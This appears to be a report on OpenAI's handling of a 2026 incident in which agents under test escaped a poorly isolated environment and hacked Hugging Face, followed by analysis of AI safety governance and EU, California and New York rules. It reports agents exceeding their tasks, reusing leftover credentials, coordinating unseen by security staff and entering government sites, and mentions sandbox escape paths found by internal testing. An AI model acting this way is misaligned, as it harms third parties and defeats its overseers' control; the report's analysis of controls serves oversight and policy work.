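The technical report lists most of the improvements under the heading "Changes made", but many items begin with "is developing" or "will". By 26 August, OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym, removed the software service from the research environment, locked away the research model's weights and stopped using the model. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. The alerts that paged researchers and security engineers were working, and the 30-minute rule was in force.

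OpenAI was still working on much of the rest, including the severity thresholds and decision rights, a company-wide tool for halting tests, and a mechanism to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems was a longer-term aim. Most of the rules for settling disagreements between teams were unfinished. These are harder to write than an alert because they determine whose work can be stopped.

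On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as a way "to track and stop AI workloads".

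The fullest update came on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models that have tools. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training is cut off from the internet and that shutdown takes no more than 35 seconds.

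| Measure | On 26 August | By 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required for tool use in reinforcement learning and tests, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | Covers all internal use with tools |
| Isolation | OpenAI was still restricting network access across its research systems | Training runs offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet |
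| Stopping a model | Paged staff could end an experiment; a company-wide tool was in development | Research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |

The shutdown itself takes 35 seconds, but in a serious case OpenAI may still take up to an hour to notify staff and let them check the alert. Automatic shutdown would remove the wait for human judgement, but a false alarm could then interrupt an expensive training run before anyone had checked the alert.

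### Bad isolation or bad behaviour

A sceptical security engineer could describe the incident as an ordinary failure to isolate dangerous code. OpenAI was running programs designed to attack software, with their safeguards off, and it connected them to a shared service that could reach the internet. Many of the programs used the same credentials. If the sandbox had been sealed, Hugging Face would have been safe whatever the agents were trying to do. Researchers who study malicious software have long had to assume that it will try to escape.

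On this view, OpenAI had an interest in making the incident sound more novel than it was. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's first statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In that statement, OpenAI called the event "unprecedented" and also described what the models could do for defenders. The lessons OpenAI drew include using several independent controls and giving each program only the access it needs, which is standard advice.

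Poor isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they kept trying. The first agents to misuse the software service did so because they lacked a file for everyday tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet. Training then rewarded some behaviour of this kind. Agents that recognised they were going beyond their task often continued anyway. When OpenAI repaired the service in July, the agents found a new way out. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model took control of the service again, using keys that the earlier agents had left behind.

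OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and system prompt (standing instructions) that it uses in its products. This partly supports the sceptical engineer, since OpenAI could have prevented much of the behaviour with measures it already had. But it also means that the models' restraint depended heavily on their software and instructions, and a customer may give an agent different instructions. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt used in July, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how far the prompt encouraged the attack.

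Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Later evidence supports them. In October, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new offline training environment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, their findings included ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a company's own testers to find these weaknesses than for a model to find them during a training run, but the results also suggest that a developer cannot expect a sandbox to stay secure without further work.

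The isolation failure better explains how another company was harmed, and it was easier to prevent than the misalignment. But misalignment better explains why fixing one flaw on 5 July did not end the problem, and it matters more for agents that need the internet to do their work.

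## Who is responsible: boards, teams and reporting lines

A company can join safety and security in three ways. It can have one committee of directors or executives oversee both kinds of work while the staff stay in separate departments. It can have separate departments follow common procedures, such as OpenAI's rule that staff pause a suspicious run if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes. An alert can page researchers and security engineers together even if the two groups don't share a manager or a budget. The company can also merge the two groups into one department, whose head controls their hiring and priorities.

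Suppose researchers want to give an agent internet access for a test and security engineers want to refuse. In a merged department, the head decides. Under shared procedures, the two teams follow a written rule, which may assign the decision to someone. A board committee would probably hear of the dispute weeks later, if at all, though it could then have the rule changed.

OpenAI has shared oversight and, since August 2026, some shared procedures. It has also merged two departments, but they were safety and research.

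### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also had seats, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency, joined in June.

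This brought the people in charge of safety and security together, but it also put the chief executive on a body that was supposed to examine the company's decisions. The Information pointed out at the time that Altman and the other three directors made up half of the eight-person board. If the four agreed, they needed only one more vote to pass a recommendation. They were unlikely to recommend anything that Altman firmly opposed.

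In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that, as a result of the committee's review, the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members.

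| | May 2024 | September 2024 | After the October 2025 restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Board committee that included employees | Independent oversight committee of the board | Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company |
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Role | Recommend changes to the full board | Oversee safety and security processes; with the full board, delay a release | Govern safety and security practices across all of OpenAI |

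The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with the safety concerns. This power covers only releases, so it could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, and it does not protect a model's weights from theft before release. The committee oversees the processes that guide development, so it could have demanded better rules for tests, but nothing in the 2024 announcement gives it authority over individual experiments.

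The committee also relies on others for information. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it meets representatives of the safety and security teams. The meetings with these teams give the directors a source other than the executives whose decisions they review. But they might not have helped in early July 2026, when the leaders of OpenAI's security response did not know about the agents' message board.

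The September 2024 announcement called cybersecurity "a critical component of AI safety" and promised one framework for both, with committee-approved criteria for launching a model. OpenAI said it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to begin carrying this out. It did not list security among those teams, so the reorganisation did not create a joint safety and security department.

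In 2026, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. According to the Foundation, he will attend the operating company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, and will stay out of its model evaluations and anything there that concerns OpenAI. This addresses a conflict of interest, but it also means the government loses an experienced evaluator.

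The appointment gives the committee a member who can draw on his own research experience to question evidence about alignment. A director without that background can ask whether a test took place and whether the model passed, but it takes a specialist to ask whether the model would have behaved the same way if it had not realised it was being tested.

### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has another body with a similar name but much less formal power, the Safety Advisory Group. It consists of employees and dates from the first (beta) version of the Preparedness Framework. Under that version, as OpenAI described it, the Preparedness team studied dangerous capabilities and sent the group regular reports. The team also collected proposals for protective measures from other teams, including Security, so it was one of the places where safety and security work was supposed to come together.

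Under the April 2025 framework, the decision on a dangerous model goes through three levels:

1. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and recommends approval, further evaluation or stronger protection.
2. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
3. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The advisory group sees the evidence early and understands it but cannot stop anything on its own, while the board committee has more authority but hears later and knows less. The executives between them also answer for the company's revenue and competitive position. If they reject the group's advice, only the board committee can still object effectively under this procedure, and only if it learns of the disagreement. Automatically notifying the committee whenever leadership overrules the group would be an easy improvement.

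The group makes recommendations on both the safety and the security of a deployment, so it oversees the two together at a level below the board. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders", so it is unclear whether anyone from information security takes part.

### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the post. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Her new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

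Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can ask for a filter or a delay, but it can no longer change what the training rewarded. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident supports this argument. Agents had learned to cheat and to cooperate without permission during training, long before the hacking tests, and a final inspection could have found those habits but not prevented them.

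Wired first reported the reorganisation on Friday 10 July, the day before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so the reorganisation was not a response to that incident.

The idea was not new. When the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, OpenAI moved the team's researchers into the wider research organisation. Several safety experts told The Information that keeping them separate might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create "an us-versus-them dynamic". But Jan Leike, one of the leaders who resigned, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a problem that a new reporting line may do little to solve.

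### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The next change is harder to establish because OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about it. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI continued the work but divided it among existing groups, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks.

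An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carries this denial above the original article and notes that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects.

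The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as a team. OpenAI is right that the work goes on and that one executive is in charge of it. But OpenAI's statement did not name a head of Preparedness, and the previous head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved after about five months to a narrower job on the implications of AI that improves itself. If a team needs its own leader and a common assessment of all the dangers, the *Financial Times* seems closer to the truth.

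One advantage of dividing the work by subject is that a cyberattack specialist who works beside the people building the model can notice a new ability within days. The Next Web also mentions a familiar weakness of central risk teams, which is that colleagues can file a warning with the team and then forget it.

The disadvantage appears when a danger spans more than one subject. For example, a model that can both break into computers and do AI research might alter the code that trains its successor, and neither the cybersecurity lead nor the self-improvement lead would necessarily treat this as their problem. Somebody has to look for such combinations. At present that person appears to be Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety systems work.

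In early August, after the change, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI could still stop dangerous work. It is weaker evidence that the new structure works, since the company has not said who made the decision, and some of the testing may have begun under the old structure.

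### Where security reports

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the August changes as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The phrase suggests a larger merger than the company described. Chen's memo announced the move of the safety teams, and the August statement concerned people who assess dangerous capabilities, including a research leader for cybersecurity. Studying how well a model can hack is a different job from protecting the company's network. Neither The Next Web nor CTech reports that the information security department moved, or names the executive it reports to.

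The available evidence suggests that safety and security had separate reporting lines at OpenAI. In May 2024, the head of security sat on the new committee as an equal of three heads of safety teams. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its teams. The council was advisory, so it added expertise without changing who managed whom. In August 2026, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident still described safety and security as different groups that had to be brought together for a response.

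Separate reporting lines may even be an advantage. If security reported to the head of research, the person who wanted an experiment to continue would also manage the people with the strongest technical means of stopping it. Security engineers can cut off a network connection or revoke a credential without persuading anyone that a model is misaligned. Since July, safety researchers at OpenAI have worked under a research executive, which makes an independent security department more valuable.

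### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Companies publish rules for approving a model more readily than organisation charts. All four of these companies had such rules in 2025. The comparison below describes that year's arrangements and may not match today's, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their rules.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards against both misuse and theft were good enough. If they decided to release the model, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders.

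That arrangement ensures that someone compares the safety and security judgements, but it concentrates oversight of both and relies heavily on the chief executive. It would also fit awkwardly with Anthropic's current recommendation that developers of the most dangerous models guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. A company that takes this threat seriously needs someone other than the chief executive to confirm that the controls work.

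Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review the plan for dealing with a model that came close to a dangerous capability. A committee is harder for one person to dominate, but outsiders may find it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, left the final decision on deployment to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* also gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further protections.

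| Company | Who decided on releasing a dangerous model, under its 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who informed the board and the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies reviewed the response plan |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
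| Meta | A leadership team |

In all five companies, management made the decision to release. OpenAI also had a board committee with an announced power to delay a release, which on paper is the strongest check in the table. These rules do not show whether any of the companies had a merged safety and security department, because approving a release and managing security engineers are different jobs. A company may require its security chief to approve the protection of the model weights even though the security chief reports to the head of engineering, whose project a refusal would delay.

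In June 2026 Meta recruited the three founders of Virtue AI, along with other members of its team. The start-up sold automated attack testing, filters for agents as they run, and AI governance tools. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reports that Bo Li and Dawn Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental AI research lab. Meta did not disclose the terms.

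Axios described the three as leaders in AI security, while Meta's internal memo said their work would help keep its systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy". The same people can do both jobs because testing an agent against attacks also uncovers unsafe behaviour. Meta placed them in its AI organisation under two different managers, which is closer to OpenAI's integration of safety with research than to a joint department with corporate security. This placement should help them influence how Meta builds its agents, but whether they can keep an unsafe agent from reaching users depends on Friedman, Fergus and the people above them.

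### Early warning and the power to refuse

People who work closely on a model can notice a problem early and fix it with little work, but people outside the project find it easier to say no, because their pay, promotion and friendships depend less on its success. Critics of OpenAI's July reorganisation argued that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

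Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The version "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

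This is good evidence for integration, since people close to the model saw the fault and the company acted before customers had the product. It is a weak test of independence, because Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down and AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House the next day. A safety leader who recommends a delay at such a moment has the chief executive on her side. A harder test would be recommending a delay when the model is profitable, a competitor is about to launch and an executive considers the remaining risk acceptable.

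David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published a broader criticism in *The Atlantic* in October. He had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it hurried from one launch to the next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error".

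Robinson's remedy was redundancy. Nuclear plant operators and airlines expect people to make mistakes, so they plan slowly and add layers of protection until no single error can cause a disaster. Robinson did not expect AI companies to work out how to do this on their own. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

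Redundancy depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose that staff inside a research team miss a serious flaw 10 per cent of the time, and that a separate group of reviewers misses it 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in only 3 per cent of cases. Now add a 5 per cent chance of something that defeats both groups at once, such as an executive who overrules them. The chance that the flaw gets through becomes

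$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (0.10 \times 0.30) \approx 7.9\%$$

Adding reviewers under the same executive would bring this figure down towards 5 per cent but never below it. To go lower, the company has to reduce the chance that one person can defeat every layer, for example by giving the reviewers a way to reach the board. The numbers are invented, but a limit of this kind exists whenever one person might defeat every layer. Reporting lines therefore matter even when everyone involved is competent.

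The comparison with nuclear power has a weakness. Engineers can test a backup pump without the reactor learning from the test, but Robinson himself warned that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently afterwards. A capable model may also try to get around several protections in turn. Both problems make it harder to know how much safety each extra layer adds, but they are not a reason to have only one.

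OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures add layers of protection, and outside testers are less likely than employees to share the company's assumptions. But OpenAI chooses the testers and decides what to do about their findings, so all the layers can still fail together if its leadership fails.

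Frequent reorganisation also makes the right to object harder to use. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, and Jain was the third head of safety systems in about two years. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists several other departures since 2024. Someone new in the job may not know which earlier warnings the company ignored or which colleagues will support an unpopular decision. Objecting is even harder for temporary heads, since they may be candidates for the permanent post.

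A company can combine the two designs by placing most safety staff in research teams, where they can change how a model learns, and keeping a smaller group outside that can halt a run or a release and take a dispute straight to the board. The information security team could supply part of this second group, because it already controls access and is used to refusing requests from busy colleagues. It would need to hire alignment researchers or work closely with them to recognise dangers that do not look like intrusions. The arrangement would cost money, and some good experiments would have to wait for approval. OpenAI already accepts similar expense and delay when it pauses a run for an alert that may turn out to be false.

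## Pledges and laws that pair safety with security

Since 2023, governments have obtained several pledges and passed several laws that deal with safety and security together. A company cannot take back a promise to a government or ignore a law as easily as it can rearrange its teams, which OpenAI did with a memo in July 2026.

| Instrument | One document for both? | One officer for both? | Who checks |
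|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | No | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes, a published framework | No | Nobody, though anyone can read the framework |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter, July 2025 | Yes, a framework and a report on each model | Not required, though the code's suggested structure includes one | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, a published framework | No | The state attorney general |
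| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes, a published framework | No | A new state office and the attorney general |

### Two voluntary pledges

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House under the headings of safety, security and trust. For safety, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. For security, they promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who needed it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and encourage outsiders to report flaws.

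President Biden made part of the pledge compulsory in October 2023. His executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government both the results of their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The companies had said they would keep the pledge until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and they never formally withdrew it. Anthropic removed a description of the pledge from its website in March 2025, then said it remained committed to it.

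In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 signatories using public evidence. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average was 17 per cent. These scores show that outsiders could not confirm that most companies had kept this promise, but they are poor evidence that any company broke it, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences.

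In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a single safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them, both by changing how its models behave and by securing unreleased weights. Companies also promised to assign roles and resources to this work, but they could put different people in charge of safety and security.

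Four more companies signed later, and METR counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. The signatories' strongest promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause is hard to reconcile with that commitment. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds. No one had the authority to decide whether it had broken the commitment.

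### Sharing warnings between competitors

Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the risks of advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it; and capabilities of concern.

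Security companies have exchanged warnings like the first two for decades. The third comes from safety research, so the agreement gives safety and security staff a reason to use the same channel. If one company finds and shares a jailbreak that works on several models, its competitors can fix their models before the technique spreads.

The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum is not a regulator. The Forum can also pass on only what a member has recognised as important. Competitors testing similar agents would have benefited from knowing about the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May 2026, but even the leaders of OpenAI's own security response had not heard about it by early July.

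### The EU code

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect society as a whole. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Because the article is short, independent experts drafted a detailed guide to complying with it, published on 10 July 2025 as the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

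Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which still has to obey the Act, had already refused to sign when the first 26 names appeared, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

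Each signatory writes one Safety and Security Framework, which sets tiers of risk and describes the protections each tier requires. Before selling a model in the EU, the company gives a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report covers the results of safety tests, the protection of the weights and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

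On the safety side, the code requires measures such as filters, refusals and staged access. These must hold up "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks, so companies have to assume, as security engineers do, that someone will try to get around the measures.

For security, each company must define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders and a non-state group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. It must also cover any other attackers the company expects, but the code does not list states among them. This minimum is closer to RAND's SL3 than to the SL4 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend for fully automated AI research.

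An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal, including a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks and attacks by the company's own testers. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. This part of the code doesn't require a company to secure a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is a sensible way to deal with open-weight models, but the code leaves unclear whether it covers a model that is weaker overall but better at hacking.

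A year before the incidents of July 2026, the code defined insider threats to include AI models. Companies must reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company, for example by using sandboxes. OpenAI's agents instead attacked another company and left the weights where they were. Preventing such attacks falls mainly under the code's safety provisions, which require every signatory to assess risks including cyberattacks and loss of control.

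Responsibility for systemic risk covers both safety and security. In the structure that the code presumes to be adequate, a board committee oversees the risks, and executives such as the head of research manage them. Another executive, who must not be responsible for research or products, monitors that work. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety could not be the monitor because she runs research. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else or chosen another structure. The code allows either.

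### Reporting incidents to the AI Office

The deadline for a first report depends on what the model helped to cause. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A breach can be a cyberattack or the removal of weights by a thief or by the model itself, so the company does not have to determine who was responsible before reporting.

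The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the causes, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Doing that analysis properly would take both security and alignment staff.

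The Act, however, counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads to one of four listed harms, and a cybersecurity breach is not among them. The Act's definitions override the code's if the two conflict. A company that lost only some passwords or source code could therefore argue that it had no legal duty to report.

OpenAI's conduct shows how uncertain the reporting threshold is. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although nobody had died and no infrastructure had stopped working (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Yet a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). To encourage reports in doubtful cases,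 the code states that they are not an admission of wrongdoing.

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, though Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

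Its first formal step was to request information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient.

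### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to critical safety incidents. If they don't, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

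The law does not specify how secure the weights must be, and it lets companies choose their own risk thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

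1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

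A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. Stolen weights and loss of control are both on the list, but neither is reportable unless someone is hurt or the incident also fits the second or fourth description. A California State Senate press release on an earlier version of the bill made the reporting requirement sound broader, listing "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples without mentioning injury.

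The condition makes little sense for stolen weights, because nobody can recall them and a warning is most useful before anyone uses them to cause harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials also decided the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the governor had made a mistake by vetoing a broader bill in 2024.

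SB 53 is stronger on models that a company uses internally. Large developers must address the risk that such a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer tells the office of another reasonable schedule.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also requires large developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risk and the security of unreleased weights. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it and share enforcement with the attorney general.

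According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment brought several key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

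An earlier version covered more events. According to a summary on Mondaq, these included unauthorised access to weights and a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. New York's final law sets a fast deadline for a narrow set of incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it also dropped outside audits.

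### One break-in under each set of rules

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU code uses an unreleased model only inside the company. The model breaks into another firm's computer systems and copies passwords and source code. The damage comes to $5 million and nobody is hurt. The developer realises on 1 March 2027 that its model was responsible.

| Instrument | Must the developer report? | To whom | Latest date |
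|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul commitments | No | – | – |
| Frontier Model Forum | No legal duty, though members have agreed to share such information | Other members | – |
| EU code | Yes, if the rules reach an unreleased model | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 6 March |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March, if it qualified |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 4 March, if it qualified |

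The answers under American law could change if the model had hidden its actions from the developer's monitors, because the provisions on deception do not require an injury. But the deception would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

If the victim were a hospital and a patient died because the hospital's computers failed, both states would require a report. The EU deadline would still be 6 March, because the five-day limit for a breach expires before the ten-day limit for a death. The deadline would be 3 March if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

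All three sets of rules treat the theft of the same model's weights much as they treat the break-in by the model. If a burglar stole the weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have five days to report the theft under the EU code, if it applies, and no duty to report it under either state law.

### Does EU law reach an unreleased model?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that these definitions may exempt unreleased models from the duties to report incidents and maintain security. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* applies this argument to OpenAI, because the company never sold the research model that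 did most of the damage.

The code applies to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on sale, and signatories agreed to this. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so the AI Office might struggle to fine a company for breaking that promise alone.

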